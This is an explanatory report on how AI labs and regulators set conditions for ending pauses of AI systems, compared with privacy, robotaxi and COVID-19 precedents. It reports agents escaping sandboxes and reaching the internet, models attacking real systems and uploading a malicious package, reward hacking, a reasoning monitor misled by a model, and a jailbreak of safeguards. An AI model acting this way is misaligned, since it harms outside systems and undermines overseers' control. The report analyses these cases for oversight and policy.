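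OpenAI first stopped the affected run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The wider pause, which also covered some internal use, may therefore have lasted less than 11 days. The agent had done little harm, but OpenAI's safety case rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Other runs presumably depended on the same assumption about the network, so a fault in one run was a reason to stop the rest.

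The incident also tested some of the safeguards that OpenAI had announced in August. The new network controls were supposed to keep models offline even after a single breach, but in September one gap let a model get online. The run was also supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the alert had the highest priority, this was five times OpenAI's 30-minute limit.

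This is the best evidence from 2026 that a company resumed some work too early. OpenAI had restarted its largest run only 23 days earlier, citing its improved training environments, and an ordinary search task then exposed a gap in one of them. The evidence is not conclusive, because the affected run may not have been one that OpenAI paused in August, and the new controls might have limited the damage.

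OpenAI published its conditions for ending the September pause before restarting. It would wait until it had "validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming of the system". IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported the pause on 27 September, four days before the restart. The first condition had a definite test, since engineers could try the same route again and see whether it failed. The second required only that OpenAI do the red-teaming, without specifying what result would keep the models paused.

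Besides closing the gap, OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the incident, and barred internet access for frontier training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes this as building an offline world for the models. Teams of OpenAI's own agents then tried to break out of the restricted environments.

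The Tribune quotes OpenAI as reporting that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. One of the flaws was in a data-compression tool that much of the web's software uses. The agents also found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened the network restrictions and notified the makers of the affected software.

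These findings make the evidence more credible because they show that the test was hard enough to expose faults. They also show how much the earlier controls had missed. OpenAI's cautious conclusion, which The Tribune also quotes, was that it had found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. Detection helps only if someone then stops the run, which had taken hours in September. OpenAI reported improving its monitoring and shutdown systems before the restart, and those improvements were probably as important as the network repairs.

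OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. News coverage of the restart also mentioned that METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes, but this referred to fixes for flaws they had found in the July monitoring system. It is therefore not evidence for or against the October restart. No outside organisation appears to have checked the September repairs before training resumed.

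### Anthropic's cyber evaluations and training environments

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities, and an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in those incidents, had also taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests.

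In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the earliest of the three incidents had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic had started reviewing its transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted its own cyber evaluations. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks on which a model trains) for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported that this made Anthropic the second of the leading AI companies to reveal a temporary pause in advanced training. Customers kept access to Anthropic's released models throughout.

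Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic added a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape or unexpectedly reaching the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger sandboxes. For training, it built a modified version of the classifier, because a model trained under a monitor may learn to evade it.

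Anthropic also asked its outside evaluators to commit to normally running tests in a sealed sandbox, after having the model try to break out of it under close supervision. It asked them to tell the model explicitly what it may attack, and to confirm beforehand that the task has a solution, since models that cannot finish a task often look for a way around it.

To support restarting its evaluations, Anthropic reported that automated monitors had reviewed the transcripts of recent ones. The monitors found no case in which a model had broken through the company's sandbox to reach off-limits outside resources. They did find mistakes in how staff had set up sandboxes, and models had exploited some of these, though without compromising any outside system. Anthropic was still fixing the mistakes when it announced on 31 August that its evaluations were running again, so it was relying on its other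 new safeguards to contain known faults.

By then, outside cyber evaluations and most reinforcement learning had also resumed. Anthropic gave no dates for when this work stopped or restarted. Some high-risk training environments were to stay paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until an updated classifier was ready. Anthropic did state these conditions in advance for the remaining work, but it did not say what a reviewer would have to find for an environment to resume.

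Anthropic ended its pause before it understood why its models had behaved as they did. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of an exercise. By the end of August, it thought the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, but it was still investigating. The new sandboxes and classifiers were meant to contain the models, and most of the remediation was still to come, so Anthropic was relying heavily on its monitors. Restarting was still arguably reasonable, since Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened in properly sealed environments, and cyber evaluations are one way a developer finds out what its models will do.

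Anthropic later tested some of those monitors against the incidents. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Another new set, which reviews a model's written reasoning after the fact, missed the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The model had repeatedly written, wrongly, that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

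The assessment also shows how easily a company can declare a review complete too soon. Anthropic's July search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which models had internet access, including the transcript with the fourth incident. The company then ran an initial scan of about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it picked out. Anthropic found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew about.

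In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did better but were still willing in roughly 30%. Anthropic was unsure how to interpret the lower figure, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. OpenAI's finding that Astra never cheated in a simulated test calls for similar caution, since a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

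METR agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information. METR's review could change what Anthropic does next, but it was not a condition for restarting the evaluations.

Anthropic had used stricter exit rules earlier in the year. In April, it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month, though the freeze did not cover training as a whole. Many of the environments allowed reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, and staff were creating new environments faster than they could check them. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Each had to be repaired and given a new certification before it could be used in another training run.

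Even this rule depended on the people applying it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

That spring, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It gave each team strict exit criteria to meet before returning to its previous work, and most had met them by early summer. Anthropic has not published these criteria, but they show that it could write exit conditions in advance when it chose to.

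### Giving up on a model

A developer can also end a pause by abandoning whatever it paused. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had judged to fall below its standard. It does not appear to have published that standard or any conditions for the model's return. If OpenAI releases a successor instead, outsiders may never learn how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

OpenAI made a similar choice about the model behind the September incident, and did not resume training it when other frontier training resumed. According to Business Standard, OpenAI refused to continue even though the training process had already correctly penalised the behaviour. If so, engineers had no obvious scoring error to correct and would have needed another reason to trust the model.

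Anthropic took a less drastic step in February, when it noticed signs of reward hacking while training its Mythos Preview model. It discarded three days of training, returned to a version saved before the model learned the behaviour, and changed the environments that had encouraged it. This loses less work than abandoning a model, but it works only if the developer can tell when the problem began.

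In November, Anthropic postponed its next training run, with a review due in January. Reports of the decision do not mention what safety progress would satisfy the company. A review date prevents a pause from continuing merely because nobody has reconsidered it. When the review comes, the company will also have to defend any further delay, including to its investors.

### Which criteria came before the decision?

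When a developer publishes its criterion early, readers can see whether its reasons later change. In its August announcements, OpenAI first said it was holding back its largest run partly for lack of evidence of alignment, then explained the restart mainly in terms of security. Readers cannot make the same comparison for the long-horizon model, because OpenAI published its account of that pause only after ending it.

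| Pause | Published before the decision to resume | Published with the decision or later | Apparently never published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model (internal use) | Nothing | Replay of past failures; new monitoring | Required catch rate; definition of "low-severity" |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Nothing | Hardened environments; wider monitoring | Test results needed to restart |
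| OpenAI research jobs still halted on 18 August | Isolation and monitoring requirements | Little further detail | How well the controls had to perform |
| OpenAI's largest training run | Smaller-scale tests; working safeguards; more evidence of alignment | Security requirements for the training environment | How much evidence of alignment was enough |
| Astra's delayed release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Protection against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model | Pass marks for either |
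| OpenAI's September pause (training, evaluation and tool use) | Proof that the gap was closed; more red-teaming | Ban on internet access; red-teaming findings | Red-teaming result that would have prevented a restart |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | Nothing | New classifier; stronger sandboxes; rules for partners | Required detection rate |
| Anthropic training environments still paused on 31 August | Manual review or an updated classifier | No restart announced in that post | What the review had to find |
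| GPT-6.1 Astra's release | Nothing beyond an unspecified "bar" | No decision to resume | The bar itself |

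## What terms have governments set for restoring suspended AI systems?

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused their own work, each company decided for itself when it had done enough to restart. When a government suspends a system, the company has to meet the government's conditions and so needs to know what they are. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline without publicly stating the conditions for restoring them, then lifted the restrictions 18 days later on terms it has only partly disclosed. Regulators in Italy, South Korea and California had already suspended AI products. The Italian regulator published a list of conditions with deadlines, while the California regulator gave its conditions to the company privately.

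### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers blocked many cybersecurity requests, including some that were probably harmless. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that a source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times of its plan to release Fable 5 and that the government had not objected.

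Amazon researchers then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon alerted officials on the evening of 11 June. The next day, according to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down but didn't explain the threat. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 pm, it received an order from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model. Because the company could not check its users' nationality, it cut off everyone.

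Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, so it was unclear whether either power covered people sending prompts to a model over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

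The choice of law also affected how the order could end. The department had to judge the risk of diversion, meaning the chance that the models would reach the wrong people. But a fault in Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the order. A better classifier makes the model less useful to a foreign intelligence service that gains access, but does not stop that service from opening an account.

Formally, Anthropic could apply for a licence or persuade the department to rescind the order. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use for either decision, who would make it, and how long it would take. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published their letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested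 that the department publish the steps needed to remove the threat, so that people could stop guessing at the department's motives.

### What was the government worried about?

Anthropic said the bypass exposed no capability unique to its new models. It tested this claim by giving the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit reproduced it, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who heads a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

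Officials saw the bypass as far more serious. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that they believed it gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

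The published evidence supports Anthropic's position on what the researchers demonstrated. It gives weaker support on what else the technique could have done, because a few successful examples don't show where a bypass stops working. Anthropic responded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, despite thousands of hours of red-teaming before the release.

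The two sides may also have been applying different tests. Tech Policy Press distinguishes an approach based on incremental risk, meaning how much more a model lets an adversary do than existing tools allow, from one based on the model's capabilities. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong argument under the first approach, but it matters much less to someone worried about what Mythos could do if its safeguards failed. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration.

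Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, and had shown a "lack of seriousness". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything.

These explanations imply different criteria for resumption. If the bypass was the problem, a tested repair should have been enough. If officials feared the model's underlying capability, which a repair would not change, they would have needed to restrict who could use the model. If they had lost trust in Anthropic, the company would have needed to change how it dealt with them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation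 of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to.

### Mythos 5 returns first

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter, and to their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported more than 100 such US institutions, including companies and government agencies. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

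The model with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes more sense as a response to the risk of diversion than to Amazon's report, which was about getting past Fable 5's safeguards, because the department could now decide who received the model. Semafor reported that officials had been concerned about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

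Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", without explaining what they were. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

An auditor with the annex could easily check whether Anthropic was supplying only the organisations listed in it, but an organisation that was left out could not find out how to qualify. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, complained that nobody knew how the government picked the companies. Nairametrics quotes both him and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI had just limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to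 approved partners at the government's request.

Mike Britton, chief information officer of the security company Abnormal AI, told ITPro that a controlled rollout to vetted US organisations was the right way to release a model this capable (*Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*). His argument is compatible with Coleman's, since the department could have vetted users against published criteria.

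### What changed by 30 June

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier against the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests to Fable 5 go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. Anthropic says that when the classifier misses a case, the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

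A block rate per attempt can be misleading if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's claim that the leaked answers are too vague to be useful therefore matters as much as the 99% block rate. That rate also covers only the technique Amazon had found, so it is weak evidence that new techniques would be blocked.

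The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not say how many more. Without that number, outsiders cannot judge the trade-off, since a classifier that blocked every request would score 100%. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms over time. It later narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier, which had been blocking requests that were almost certainly benign, but that change did not affect the June classifier.

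The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is reassuring, though it is Anthropic's account of CAISI's findings. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is harder to explain why the department required the models to be offline on 12 June but let them return on 30 June.

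Anthropic still believed that the reported technique had only given access to routine defensive work. It had therefore built a safeguard against behaviour it did not consider dangerous, and accepted more false alarms as a result. That was probably reasonable in order to get the model back, but it suggests that Anthropic was aiming to satisfy the department rather than meet a standard of its own.

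Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His letter said Anthropic had committed to actively look for and address security risks, help the government develop protocols and standards that would also cover later models, and report any malicious activity, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald.

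Anthropic's own announcement was more detailed:

- Before the broad release of a model that advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the government and share any new safeguards for testing.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint security research.
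- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary industry standard.

Except for the classifier, nearly all of Anthropic's promises concerned its future conduct, so the government could not have checked them before lifting the order. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Not all of Mythos 5's earlier partners regained access immediately. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to widen access, although it no longer needed a licence, so an informal restriction remained after the order was lifted.

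Anthropic also began drafting a way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily someone could learn the technique. Anthropic's evidence suggests Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first factor. With an agreed scale, the two sides could have argued in June about something more specific than whether the company was taking the matter seriously. But the scale would measure only how bad a jailbreak is, so someone would still have to decide what repair is good enough to restore a model.

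### The reimposition clause

A reimposition clause is a stated right or rule to restore a pause if conditions worsen or promises are broken. Lutnick's letter of 30 June contains one. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, quotes the department as reserving the right to reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

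A clause that lets a department quickly withdraw a model again can justify ending a pause earlier, because it reduces the risk of restoring the model on incomplete evidence. The department cannot predict every new jailbreak or foreign threat, so any list of triggers for withdrawal would leave gaps.

This clause places few limits on the department. Spencer Fane points out that the clause sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal, and that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed. Anthropic expects people to find some narrow jailbreaks and considers perfect resistance probably impossible. If a researcher found another one, the department could treat it as a change in circumstances, as a failure to address security risks, or as neither. Anthropic's customers, who had no say in the suspension or its end, would have even less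 idea than Anthropic what to expect.

A spokesman defended the department's speed, telling Semafor that it had protected both security and American leadership in AI "in just two weeks". Writing general rules would have taken longer. Members of Congress from both parties asked Kessler about relying on enforcement rather than rules. He replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected more rules on releasing frontier models.

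Christopher Padilla, a former head of export administration, welcomed the lifting of the controls but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

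The department could have made the clause clearer without giving up its discretion by naming who would assess a suspected breach and giving Anthropic a period to respond, except in emergencies.

### Italy's list for ChatGPT

In an order dated 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. A recent breach had exposed some users' conversations and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, gave inaccurate information about people, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

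On 12 April, the Garante published the conditions for lifting the suspension, most of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it processed data and what rights people had, and show it to Italian users before they signed up;
- base its use of data for training on consent or legitimate interest, instead of claiming that it needed the data to perform a contract;
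- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, have false information about themselves corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible;
- give people an easy way to object to the use of their data;
- ask users their age and turn away those who were too young.

Two duties had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. It also had to submit a plan for a proper age-verification system by 31 May and have the system working by 30 September. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, before either was due.

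Anyone in Italy could check much of what the Garante required of OpenAI by opening the website and looking for the notice, the objection form and the age question. It was harder to establish whether OpenAI had a valid legal basis for training. The company could claim a different basis within days, but the Garante still had to decide whether the law allowed it, and it continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned.

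The conditions matched the Garante's complaints fairly closely, except on accuracy. They did not require ChatGPT to stop making false statements about people, which OpenAI could not have guaranteed. OpenAI said that it could not yet correct such errors, and the Garante accepted its offer of deletion for people who complained instead of requiring a fix to the model.

Meeting the restart conditions brought ChatGPT back but did not settle whether OpenAI had complied with the law. In December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not been transparent and had no age-verification system. It also ordered a six-month information campaign. Its original conditions had included an information campaign, due 19 months earlier. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and said it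 would appeal.

### South Korea and DeepSeek

South Korea's suspension of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was narrower. On 15 February 2025, DeepSeek removed its app from Korean app stores on the advice of the country's Personal Information Protection Commission. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed available, so the suspension limited the number of new users while the commission investigated. The commission advised existing users to be careful about entering personal information.

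When it announced the suspension, the commission said that downloads could resume once DeepSeek had brought the service into line with Korean privacy law. It did not say publicly what DeepSeek had to change until 24 April, when it published its findings. The commission found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but had stopped doing so on 10 April.

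The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had transferred, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and publish its privacy policy in Korean. If DeepSeek accepted, it would have 60 days to report on what it had done. Downloads resumed on 28 April, four days after the findings came out and before the report was due.

These terms addressed the cause of the suspension well, since DeepSeek had stopped the most worrying transfers before the app returned. Compliance was harder to verify. Anyone could read the new privacy policy, but users had no way to confirm that DeepSeek had deleted their prompts. The commission could ask for evidence and follow up, though it also had to rely heavily on what DeepSeek reported.

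### Cruise's driverless permits

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, never completed its return to service. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the vehicles were not safe for the public to share the road with and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had first shown it video that ended at the initial stop and left out the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Cruise could still test vehicles with a safety driver, so it had a way to gather evidence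 during the suspension.

The department set no time limit on the suspension. It said publicly that it had given Cruise the steps for applying to have its permits reinstated, but it did not list them in the statement. It would approve an application only when Cruise had met the requirements to its satisfaction. People who shared the streets with Cruise's cars therefore knew that conditions existed but could not tell how strict they were or how close Cruise was to meeting them.

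Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November to change how their software responded after a collision. The update addressed the pull-over manoeuvre but could not resolve the complaint that the company had misled its regulator. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to officials, but a poor internet connection had hampered them, and they had not told the officials about the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

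General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. California had not reinstated Cruise's driverless permits by then. General Motors might have given up anyway, so this does not prove that the requirements were too strict. But California and the Commerce Department both faced a technical fault and a loss of trust. California waited for both to be resolved, whereas Lutnick took less than three weeks to accept promises about future cooperation.

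### Which duties can wait?

| | Terms public before the return? | Could outsiders check them? | Did they address the cause? | Duties after the restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | Barely; Anthropic published a block rate and described CAISI's verdict | Yes, if the cause was the bypass; less clearly if it was capability or trust | Yes, without public deadlines |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Yes, 16 days before | Mostly | Largely, though false statements about people could continue | Yes, with dates |
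| DeepSeek in South Korea | In general from February; in detail four days before | Partly; not the deletion of data | Yes | Yes, with a report due within 60 days |
| Cruise in California | No; Cruise received them privately | No | Unknown | None announced; the permits did not return |

In all three cases where the system returned, the company still had obligations to meet afterwards. Deferring an obligation is easiest to justify when the delay doesn't recreate the danger that led to the pause. Italy's information campaign is a good example, since two more weeks without newspaper notices put nobody at much additional risk. Deferring the age-verification system is more debatable, because the Garante had suspended ChatGPT partly to protect children, yet for up to five months it accepted an age question that a child could answer falsely.

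DeepSeek had to delete old prompts, and the data stayed exposed for as long as it delayed. Blocking new downloads did not protect the people whose data DeepSeek had already sent. The block was useful only as pressure on the company, and the commission gave up that pressure when it let the app return.

A regulator that postpones a duty needs another way to enforce it. South Korea's commission could turn an accepted recommendation into a binding order. Italy's Garante could impose fines, but took almost 20 months after ChatGPT's return to announce one. The Commerce Department can act within hours, as it showed in June, but it has not said publicly what Anthropic must do and by when. Italy's list of deadlines would have worked better with a clause reimposing restrictions if a deadline was missed. Missing the September 2023 deadline for age verification would then have led to a new restriction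 that autumn instead of a fine the following year.

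## What happened when COVID-19 restrictions were eased by preset criteria, and does it carry over to AI?

Italy's data protection authority wrote its ChatGPT conditions for a single company, OpenAI, which had already blocked the service. The COVID-19 pandemic provides much broader experience with preset criteria. In the spring of 2020, the US government and the World Health Organization (WHO) published general conditions for easing restrictions, which researchers could then compare with what dozens of US states did. Most states reopened without meeting all the published criteria. Eight weeks later, the epidemic was no longer shrinking in 42 of 51 jurisdictions (the 50 states and the District of Columbia).

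### The American and WHO criteria

The White House's *Opening Up America Again*, which President Trump announced on 16 April 2020, proposed "gating criteria" for a state or region to satisfy before it began to reopen:

- **Symptoms:** reports of flu-like illness and of COVID-like illness both follow a downward trajectory over 14 days.
- **Cases:** confirmed cases fall over 14 days, or the share of tests that come back positive falls while the number of tests holds steady or rises.
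- **Hospitals:** hospitals can treat every patient without resorting to crisis care, and at-risk health workers have a robust testing programme.

The 14 days are a persistence requirement. A state also had to satisfy all three groups of criteria, so a steep fall in cases could not make up for overwhelmed hospitals. The criterion for cases was looser because a state could meet it in either of two ways. Read literally, the condition about the number of tests applied only to the second way, so a state could have met the first, which used confirmed cases, by testing fewer people.

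Reopening then had three phases. Restaurants, cinemas and gyms could open in phase one with strict distancing, while schools and bars stayed shut. Schools could open in phase two, and workplaces could return to full staffing in phase three. Before each new phase, a state had to satisfy the gating criteria again and show no evidence of a rebound. If satisfying the criteria took another 14 days each time, a state would have needed at least four weeks to get from phase one to phase three. Under the guidelines, states were also supposed to restart a phase or return to an earlier one if infections rebounded. But officials could tailor the criteria to local circumstances, and governors had discretion over the phases.

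The guidelines did not define a "downward trajectory". *Development of the United States Environmental Protection Agency's Facilities Status Dashboard* describes how the EPA had to create its own definition for its buildings. Its analysts averaged the figures over three days and counted a trend only if it was statistically significant at the 5% level. A trend also does not measure the number of cases, so a state whose daily cases fell from 5,000 to 4,500 could pass while one whose cases rose from 10 to 12 could fail.

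WHO's *Considerations in adjusting public health and social measures* (2020), also from 16 April, aimed at low-level or no transmission. Its six criteria covered control of transmission, health-system capacity, workplaces, imported cases, public engagement, and high-risk places such as care homes. WHO advised countries to wait at least two weeks between easing steps, according to Reuters' *Lockdowns should be lifted in two-week stages to stem COVID-19 spread* (2020).

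In May, WHO's *Public health criteria to adjust public health and social measures* (2020) added measurements for judging whether the epidemic was under control, whether hospitals could cope with a resurgence, and whether officials could detect one. The main measure of control was the effective reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. After *n* rounds of infection, an outbreak is about *R*ⁿ times its original size, so it shrinks when *R* is below 1 and grows when *R* is above 1.

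| | White House, April 2020 | WHO, May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Downward trend over 14 days | *R* below 1 for at least two weeks |
| Level of infection | None | Supporting measures, such as under 5% of tests positive for two weeks |
| Hospitals | Can treat all patients without crisis care | Enough beds for expected new patients, or room for 20% more cases |
| Detection | Tests for at-risk health workers; contact tracing as a separate state duty | Supporting measures, such as reporting new cases within 24 hours |
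| Combining the answers | All criteria, before each phase | Three yes-or-no answers determine a high, intermediate or low risk level |

WHO was less strict about requiring countries to meet every criterion. A country that answered "no" to one question received a higher risk rating, which it could use to decide which restrictions to keep. WHO called its criteria "not prescriptive" and its thresholds indicative, partly because some countries lacked the data to apply them.

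### Why two weeks?

WHO explained that two weeks was the maximum incubation period (the time between infection and symptoms) and the minimum period for assessing a change in trend. After symptoms appear, patients still have to get tested and wait for the result. *Estimating the Impact of Statewide Policies to Reduce Spread*, a study of Colorado, put the average delay from infection at about 12 days for a case report and 13 days for hospitalisation.

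These delays could mislead anyone who checked too early. Eighteen days after Colorado's stay-at-home order ended, the researchers saw no increase in hospitalisations. But because of the 13-day delay, their data covered infections only up to 2 May, five days after the order ended.

By the same arithmetic, a two-week gap between phases could reveal little about the latest easing step. With a 12-day delay, the cases reported two weeks after a step mostly reflect infections from its first two days. Fourteen days of falling cases were therefore better evidence that an epidemic was shrinking under restrictions than that the latest step had been safe. Deaths took even longer to respond, so WHO asked for a three-week decline in deaths and a two-week decline in hospital admissions.

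### How many states waited?

Trump said the White House benchmarks for reopening "must be met before advancing each phase". An AP analysis found that many states reopened while daily cases and infection rates were flat or still rising. South Carolina began easing on 20 April, four days after the guidelines came out. A tracker run by health-policy groups and Duke University found that only Kentucky and North Dakota met the criteria (United States of Care, *Only Kentucky And North Dakota Meet White House Criteria For Reopening*). The AP analysis and the tracker were quick checks made during the epidemic, and neither was peer-reviewed.

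The best peer-reviewed count uses WHO's measures instead. Tsai, Harling and colleagues (2020), in *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Transmission in the United States*, examined all 50 states and the District of Columbia. When the states first eased restrictions, only nine had kept the share of positive tests below 5% over the previous 14 days, but 46 had brought *R* below 1, meaning their epidemics were shrinking. A rule that required only a shrinking epidemic would have let nearly all of them reopen, so the number counted as ready depends heavily on the criterion.

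### What happened after restrictions eased

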